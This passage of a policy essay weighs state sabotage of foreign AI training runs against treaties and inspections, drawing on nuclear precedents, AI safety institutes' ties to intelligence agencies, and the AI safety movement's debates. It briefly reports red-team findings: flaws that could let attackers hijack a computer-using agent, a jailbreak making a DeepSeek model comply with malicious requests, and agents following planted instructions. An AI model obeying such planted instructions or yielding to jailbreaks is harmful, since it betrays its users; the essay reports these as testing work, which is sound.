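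The model has only one round, treats each country as a single decision-maker and assumes that governments know *C*. A pause in the model is temporary and somebody still wins afterwards, whereas the draft might delay that win for decades. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing polls, expert statements and the creation of AI safety institutes, though they think there is currently limited room for a moratorium. Public fear reduces the need for force only if it changes what leaders believe.

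### What force and inspections did in Iraq

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. It found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic and when their foreign policies diverged. Governments mostly targeted their enemies' programmes rather than enforcing a rule on every state.

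Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is an example of force without a shared rule. The reactor was under international inspection, but Israel decided alone that this was not enough. As Braut-Hegghammer found, the raid intensified Iraq's nuclear effort. Dan Reiter reported in 2005 that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also hid the new work. An American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list when it began bombing in January 1991, but inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey*.

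The UN inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had international backing that Israel had lacked when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council had ordered Iraq to disarm, sanctions would continue until it did, and the coalition could resume bombing. The inspectors uncovered and dismantled a nuclear programme that the bombing had mostly missed. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. This is the best historical evidence for combining force with inspections, but Iraq had just lost a war, and nobody can expect to defeat China or the United States before inspecting their AI projects.

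The arrangement broke down partly because an enforcer abused it. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspection teams for three years to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, without the UN's knowledge. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Without inspectors there, Western governments overestimated what weapons Iraq had, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

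Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent for Protective Actions, but it also points to a risk in their draft agreement. The agreement's technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China, including a register of the location and contents of every large chip cluster. That register could be used as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues could reply that Iraq had no inspectors in America, whereas the United States and China would each hold the other's register and have the same reason not to misuse it. This would reassure China more than it would reassure a smaller member with no seat on the council.

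### Iran before and after the bombing

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000, whereas Stuxnet had broken about 1,000 at most. Iran also cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent. The American government estimated that Iran would then need a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

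On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations under the NPT. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. No rule authorised either country to attack. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

The attacks wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but they also left inspectors unable to track its uranium. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but in November the IAEA reported that it still couldn't visit the bombed enrichment plants or verify where the material was. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in early 2026, and the fighting was "stalled" in late September, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).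 A defender of the strikes could say that a state with no working centrifuges is less dangerous than a closely inspected one with thousands. This may be true for a few years, but it is harder to check without full inspections.

### Why AI is harder to police than uranium

Iran can't copy its uranium, but a developer can copy a model. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over an ordinary one-gigabit connection, the copy would take

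8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 13 minutes

If B's company has saved a copy elsewhere, destroying the data centre will not destroy the model. Unlike uranium, which inspectors can weigh, a model is a file, and inspectors can't prove that a country has deleted every copy. The draft restricts training because enforcement has to come before anyone finishes a dangerous model. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, inspectors could still dismantle a programme after a country had hidden it for years.

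Chips are more like centrifuges, because a country that loses them needs new ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines used to print the most advanced designs. If the agreement's members controlled the supply of chips and of these machines, seizing or destroying a project's chips could hold it back for years. This would be less reliable against China, which has a growing chip industry. Cyber sabotage that leaves the chips working would gain much less time.

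### Enforcers who are also suspects

The countries best able to enforce the agreement are also the most likely to break it. Every decision of the Executive Council requires consensus, so either China or the United States could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that its own attack was disproportionate.

Scher and colleagues based these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed an important rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The draft makes inspections of its two strongest members harder to obtain than inspections under the convention.

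The veto would prevent either country from openly approving a dangerous project of its own, because American and Chinese inspectors would both be stationed at declared sites and either could refuse a training run. It would not cover secret projects. If the United States suspected one in China and China blocked the inspection, the United States would have to rely on its spies and decide whether to attack. The two countries would then be back in something close to MAIM, though with a clearer red line and better information.

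The Security Council would not solve the enforcement problem, because each of its five permanent members can veto sanctions or military action against itself and its friends. When the Council condemned the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, it said that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no penalty, and the United States would have blocked one.

Abecassis has described the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison is useful for dealing with a third country, but those coalitions faced an outside enemy, whereas the countries most likely to build superintelligence are the agreement's two founding members.

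Scher and colleagues accept the vetoes because they think neither power would join without that protection, which is probably right. They mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or moving important data centres to third countries that could confiscate them. Confiscation would be much safer than a missile strike, but both powers would have to keep some of their most valuable computers abroad.

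### Where diplomacy stands

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. At the summit, four months after the two leaders met in Beijing, their governments agreed to hold regular talks and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

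*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that China's statement refers simply to "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

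In MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, the two powers first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next, they set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel is part of the second step, but neither government has announced that it will notify the other of training runs. Their leaders also seem to put very different values on *C*. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control.

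On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

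Sabotage can't supply these parts of an agreement, and they would be useful even if nobody agreed on penalties. A year is very short, though. The United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent talks to complete their 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Washington is also relying on its own companies' promises. In September Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government that doesn't inspect its own developers will find it hard to offer foreign inspectors access to them.

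### Whether the threat brings states to the table

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. Libya offers some support for this idea. It agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, though it had been negotiating before the invasion and also wanted relief from sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after both sabotage and sanctions, so it is hard to credit either one alone. The American and Chinese governments, however, began talking about AI without any publicly known sabotage of each other's projects.

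A threatened state can also hide its work. It is more likely to do so if it expects a secret site to be safer than a declared one, and past attacks give it reason to. Osirak was a declared reactor under inspection when Israel bombed it, while Iraq's secret sites survived for another decade. Iran's main enrichment plants were also under inspection when they were bombed in 2025. A government that concludes secrecy is safer will tell inspectors as little as it can. An AI developer could spread its chips over many small sites, which inspectors would struggle to find.

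The threat is more likely to encourage openness if it applies only to projects that stay outside the agreement. A could promise not to attack any site that inspectors can visit freely, even if it dislikes what the company is doing there, and to take its complaints to the council instead. India and Pakistan made a simpler bargain in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have fought since then, but they have exchanged lists of the facilities' locations every January since 1992.

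## What offensive use does to cooperation between AI safety institutes

The lists that India and Pakistan exchange would help an enemy choose targets, but each country has promised not to attack the sites on them. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, send each other information that an attacker could use, but their governments have made no similar promise. If A sabotaged the company in B, officials in other countries would wonder whether information they had shared with A's institute had helped.

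### What the institutes exchange

Some of this information is far more useful to an attacker than the rest.

| What one institute tells another | How it helps the recipient | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Makes results from two countries comparable | Very little |
| Test results | Shows which models are dangerous | Choose which projects to attack |
| Early warning of a dangerous ability | Gives time to prepare defences | Use the ability before the defences are ready |
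| Weaknesses in models, safeguards or sandboxes | Lets developers fix them | Break in, or make a model misbehave |

In 2025 the American institute told OpenAI about two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with other tricks to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Before the fix, a spy who obtained the report could have used it to help build such an attack.

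### A network that dropped the word "safety"

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed and first met in San Francisco. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. By October 2026 the American body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation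 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The British and French institutes already had ties to intelligence and defence agencies. The British institute grew out of a taskforce whose advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When it changed its name, the government said the institute would work with the defence ministry's research laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. France placed its institute under the government's defence and national security secretariat.

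The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. In the week of the San Francisco meeting, the institute set up a taskforce on national security testing with the NSA, the rest of the Defense Department and several other agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The other members therefore joined the network knowing that the American institute worked alongside the NSA.

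Most of their joint work is on test methods. Members have tested models together, and they finished their first guidance for outside evaluators around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers topics including how to choose benchmarks and how to get a model to perform at its best. The network, which abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, describes this work as a new focus on the science behind evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). An attacker would gain little from any of it, so members could keep working on the guidance long after they had stopped telling each other about unfixed flaws.

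China is not a member of the network, so if B is China, A's institute has no formal channel through the network to warn B's. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. It was set up largely to represent China in international discussions, not as a government testing agency like AISI.

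### How sharing breaks down

Suppose a third country, C, belongs to the network along with A. C's institute finds a flaw in sandbox software that developers in many countries use, including the company in B. It reports the flaw to A's institute so that A's developers can protect themselves. But A's institute shares a taskforce with A's intelligence service, and an analyst at the service reads the report. Before the company installs a fix, the service uses the flaw to break into its systems and stop the training run.

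When B's investigators publish what they found, C's officials recognise the flaw. They might send A fewer technical details next time, wait until C's own developers are safe, or send nothing. Any of these would leave A's developers exposed for longer.

C may react in the same way if A is innocent, because somebody else could have found the flaw independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that C sees a 10 per cent chance that A's institute passes reports to attackers. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a flaw C has reported will turn up in an attack. If it doesn't, the chance is 5 per cent. C can then update its estimate:

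odds after an event = odds before × (chance of the event if A passes reports on ÷ chance if it doesn't)

One such attack multiplies the odds by four, from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9, and raises C's estimate from 10 to 31 per cent. A year without an attack multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the estimate would take eight such years to fall back to about 10 per cent. If misuse of a report would do five times as much harm as a repair does good, C will share only while its estimate is below 20 per cent, so a single attack would make it stop. After that, years without an attack would do little to reassure C, because A would have no new reports to misuse.

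C can't resolve its doubts by asking A's institute, which would deny passing on the report whether or not it had done so. The institute also might not know what the intelligence service did with the report, much as the UN didn't know that American spies were using its inspectors in Iraq. A wouldn't let C search the service's files either. Even an honest institute might be unable to promise that the flaw would be fixed, because its government could decide to keep it secret under a procedure like the American equities process.

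### The Dual_EC_DRBG affair

NIST has been through a similar crisis. Companies worldwide use its encryption standards, and in 2006 it approved a method for generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. Encryption depends on unpredictable random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can often work out the keys.

The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but extremely hard to work backwards. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ*, and uses *sP* to make its next secret number. Somebody who sees the output shouldn't be able to find *sP*. But if whoever chose the points knew a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*, then

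*e* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*eQ*) = *sP*

That person could use one output to work out the generator's next secret number and predict everything that followed. The output leaves out 16 binary digits, so they would have to try at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007, without accusing anyone of exploiting it. NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had deliberately written a weakness into the standard. NIST said it would not knowingly weaken a standard, but within days it advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it later withdrew the algorithm. Nobody outside the NSA has publicly proved that the agency knew *e*, though few cryptographers now doubt that it did.

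In 2014, a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST published principles for developing standards, including openness and transparency. It kept working with the NSA, which American law still requires it to consult.

The weakness also helped other attackers. The American company Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewall software, and in 2012 intruders changed that software to replace *Q* with a point of their own. Juniper found the change in 2015. Bloomberg later reported that the intruders were linked to the Chinese government.

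Distrust of the NSA outlasted the Dual_EC_DRBG standard. When the agency proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, for an international standard, experts from friendly countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Reuters reported in 2017 that they feared the NSA knew how to break the ciphers, and that several mentioned Dual_EC_DRBG. Their suspicion was enough for the International Organization for Standardization to reject both ciphers in 2018, although nobody had publicly shown that either contained a back door.

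NIST recovered well. It invited cryptographers worldwide to propose post-quantum algorithms and try to break them, considered 82 from 25 countries, and published the first standards in 2024. But outsiders could test those algorithms for themselves, whereas C can't check what A's institute does with a confidential report. An AI institute accused of helping spies would therefore probably need longer to recover, and might have to accept much stricter separation from intelligence agencies.

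### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The United States has recently moved its AI testing closer to its intelligence agencies. When NIST (2026) announced new agreements in May, it explained that developers often give the American centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings. In June, President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for special review.

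The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes that review as a way to get flaws repaired before a model's release. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relays reporting that the agency was testing whether Anthropic's Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Under the order, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An allied institute that received the model on day 31 would have no way to know whether the NSA had found a flaw in the meantime and kept it secret.

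NIST's AI centre has also become less open, although NIST won back cryptographers' trust by working more openly. In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the pause in a letter his office released (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August but did not disclose the document or the measures it uses. The centre was still not publishing in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

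The clearest cases of withheld cooperation came from Washington. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for fear that Chinese or Russian intelligence would get them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI beforehand, which Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) described as a first. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official quoted in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) explained that "they're American companies" and said this was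 the policy for every new frontier model.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before it shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The dispute was about who would go first and had little to do with fear that a partner would misuse what it learned. It ended quickly. The administration had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister for the reversal.

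No institute is publicly known to have withheld a finding because it feared that an ally's spies would use it. This is only weak evidence that none has, since an institute with that fear would have good reason to keep quiet. Still, the United States stayed in the network while its testing moved closer to the NSA, and the members completed their guidance in July. The Canadian institute, writing for the network, recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive details about cyberattacks, weapons and ways around safeguards. Its stated reason, preventing misuse, is a good one, so even a visible drop in sharing wouldn't prove that trust had fallen.

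Relations with China were much worse to begin with. Since June 2025, CAISI's official tasks have included evaluating "adversary" AI systems, and that autumn it published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, one model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow planted malicious instructions. DeepSeek's engineers could use these findings to make their models safer. But Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted, and the comparison also covered cost and performance, so Chinese officials could easily read it as advertising for American companies.

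CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help because it could download them. To test a model that a Chinese developer hadn't released, CAISI would need the developer's help, and would have to persuade it that the results wouldn't reach American hackers. China already acted on a similar suspicion when it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

### What the institutes gain from security agencies

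An institute with no ties to intelligence agencies or the military would be worse at its job. Only people with security clearances can properly judge a model's answers about nuclear weapons, and an agency that tracks foreign hackers knows which abilities would help them most. The same agencies can warn an institute that someone is trying to steal the models it is testing.

The ties may also help an institute survive. Trump's administration had little interest in AI safety when it took office, but it kept the American body under a new name. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader. ABC News reports that some people expect closer contact with the White House to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes an October plan for the president's science adviser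 and the National Cyber Director to oversee the centre's senior staff. Neither runs an agency that attacks foreign networks, though the cyber director's office had asked the companies to keep their models from AISI. Britain's institute was well funded while it still had "safety" in its name, which suggests that funding doesn't depend on the label.

Allies also routinely share secrets with agencies that conduct offensive operations. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, all members of the network, belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and have exchanged intercepted communications for decades. Such arrangements can survive serious disputes. In 2015 Germany's foreign intelligence service cut back its joint internet surveillance with the NSA after learning that the Americans had sought information on European targets, but it resumed the work within a year.

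This is a strong reply in the case of those allies, because each gets enough intelligence from the others to tolerate some misuse. Kenya and Singapore are outside the Five Eyes and have less to bargain with, and China would be giving information to the agency most likely to use it against Chinese companies. Security ties may therefore deepen cooperation within a small group while making wider cooperation harder.

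Officials face this choice in a crisis too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members while criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. In each, the officials discussed whether to keep threat intelligence among a few trusted countries or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. They also found negotiations with other countries too slow to help. An institute that wanted to share widely could agree in advance that every flaw goes straight to the developer, with a deadline for repair, and that no attacking agency sees it first. A's government would have to give up some flaws it could have used in attacks, and C would still have to trust A to keep the agreement.

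### The Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a promise made in November 2026, will test whether governments are ready to share more widely. It starts from the position that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier AI alone, and its signatories say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems. On more specific points, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help, according to the text in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The French group CeSIA says the Call lacks teeth, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

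The Dutch list of signatories has nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the states, Britain, Canada, France and Japan are members of the institutes' network, while Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone have no seat of their own in it. The United States and China are not on the list, though the Call is open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

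Incident alerts should be easier to share than details of unfixed flaws, because an alert can describe what an AI system did without explaining how to make another system do it. Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach. If an agent breaks into a ministry in Sierra Leone and the other signatories hear within a few days, the Call will have widened sharing. If only Britain and Canada hear that quickly, it will have added little to what allies already do.

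## What the AI safety movement risks by endorsing sabotage

Unlike governments, the researchers, charities and campaigners who make up the AI safety movement have little to rely on besides their reputation. Suppose a safety group in A learns of the engineers' fears six weeks before the training run in B ends, and a journalist asks whether A should sabotage the run. Saying yes might help persuade A's government, but it might also lose the group the trust of people in both countries whose help it needs.

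### Predicting, enforcing and urging

The group could give three answers that a hurried journalist might report in the same way. It could predict that A will attack the run, because frightened states do such things. It could support an agreement under which every country, including A, would ban training runs this large and be ready to use force to stop anyone who broke the ban. Or it could urge A's government to sabotage the company in B now.

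People can predict sabotage while dreading it. Supporters of enforcement want force in some circumstances, but under a rule that would also stop the attacking state's own companies. People who urge sabotage want force used against a rival and may ask nothing of their own side, so it helps to ask whether a speaker would accept the same treatment of a project at home.

Published statements don't always clearly either predict sabotage or urge it. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly predict it and deny urging it, though they also give advice on making threats. The CNAS report is closer to urging sabotage because it concerns only China's project, but it proposes no more than a rehearsal. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known call for enforcement, which many people misread.

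### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an essay for TIME, called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed members to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

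The essay soon came up at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky later complained in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) that opponents had misquoted him as calling for "bombing" or even "nuking" data centres. The nuclear claim was false, because he opposes using nuclear weapons first, though he wanted members to go ahead with a conventional strike even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. "Bombing" is a fair word for an airstrike, but it leaves out the worldwide ban, which would have closed American projects too.

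Yudkowsky's critics had a stronger case about countries that never joined the treaty. Treaties normally bind only their members, and Yudkowsky conceded that threatening an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's raid on Osirak as a precedent. In an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a critic replied that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without signing a treaty to bomb anyone suspected of having a reactor.

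People who shared Yudkowsky's worries about AI also disagreed about his essay. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk, one reader feared that it would damage the movement's credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI. Another, who put the chance of catastrophe below 20 per cent, called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. Others thought Yudkowsky had been honest about what it would take to control a technology more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

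### The 2025 book and the 2026 essay

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this time naming sabotage. According to a hostile review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and have an international coalition destroy rogue data centres through "cyberattacks or sabotage". MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the idea into legal form, but describes its numerical limits as guesses that need further study.

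In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. Lawful force, at its best, is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", because people know the rule and can obey it. He would have the United States and China warn even North Korea, which has perhaps 50 nuclear bombs, that they would use conventional weapons to destroy an unmonitored data centre. He thinks plain warnings prevent wars, and cites a view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's diplomatic language for weakness.

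By this standard, secretly sabotaging the company in B would not be lawful force. The company broke no agreed rule and had no warning, so its managers couldn't have avoided the attack by obeying. One reader of the essay objected that states can be as capricious as anyone else, and covert operations are a good example.

Yudkowsky also argues that ruining one AI company would achieve little, because others would buy the chips instead. He was explaining why private violence can't prevent extinction, but the argument applies almost as well to a government that sabotages one foreign developer while its own companies keep working. Someone who accepts his case for enforcing a worldwide ban therefore has good reason to reject one-sided sabotage.

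### Trust in Beijing and influence in Washington

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. If a Western participant later urged Washington to hack a Chinese developer, Chinese colleagues might be reluctant to meet that person again, and the Chinese government might ask them why they had met at all. These effects are plausible but have not been measured.

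A group that endorses sabotage can't count on Chinese readers seeing its conditions. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the CNAS report, as Wilkins noted. A week later, the technology site TechRadar ran the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), attributing the proposal to a former Obama official. The report had recommended holding an exercise, so a qualified endorsement of sabotage would probably be distorted too.

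An AI safety group that wants Washington to sabotage only Chinese projects would seem to be serving the US government's interests. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Such a group can't offer that assurance, and Chinese officials would have reason to treat its safety warnings as part of the American competitive effort.

Government agencies might use a safety group's arguments for sabotage to serve other purposes. The physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade President Roosevelt to pursue nuclear research in 1939 because he feared a German bomb. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. A safety group would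 have even less control over a sabotage programme than Szilard had over the bomb, because its members wouldn't be building the tools.

The movement has already split over much milder tactics. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said she had expelled the future founders of Stop AI because they wanted to break the law in protests. An attack on another country's computers would probably divide the movement more deeply.

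### What radical groups do to moderate ones

Someone who favours endorsing sabotage could argue that an extreme demand makes other demands look reasonable. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. In 1984 Herbert Haines found that outside funding for moderate civil rights organisations rose as more radical groups became active. But it is hard to tell from history alone whether the radicals caused the moderates' success.

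Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this with two experiments in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In the first, 1,116 Americans read about an animal rights group. Some read that it wanted better conditions on farms, others that it wanted to end all use of animals. Its methods also varied, from peaceful marches to blocking traffic, throwing blood on meat trucks and sometimes advocating violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. They rated their support for each group on a seven-point scale.

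| Change in the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics instead of peaceful ones | Fell from 3.94 to 2.99 | Rose from 5.01 to 5.25 |
| A radical agenda instead of a moderate one | Fell from 4.46 to 2.53 | No clear change |

The second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, had a similar result. Radical tactics by one group raised support for the other, more moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and a radical agenda again made no clear difference. The gain in each experiment was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers varied). It seems to have come from contrast, because people saw the moderate group as less radical after reading about the radical one.

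Experts who recommend state sabotage in reports and testimony have a radical agenda but use peaceful tactics. If the experimental results carry over to them, they would lose support without helping more moderate groups. However, the radical group in the first experiment sometimes advocated violence, so some listeners might treat a call for an attack as a radical tactic in itself. Moderate safety groups might then gain a little support.

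But the results may not apply well to AI safety. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which made them more likely to contrast the groups, and Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could reverse the effect by convincing the public that the groups are closely aligned. Policy experts also depend less on mass support than protesters do. They need the confidence of a fairly small number of officials, engineers and foreign scientists, who may judge a whole field by its most alarming proposal.

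### Private violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and the authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction and expressed an urge to commit murder, according to Fortune (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in July, when new details about the suspect's mental health emerged at a hearing.

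The suspect had posted 34 messages over about two years on a public forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said he had no role in the group and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, also rejected "violence and intimidation of any kind", as quoted in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

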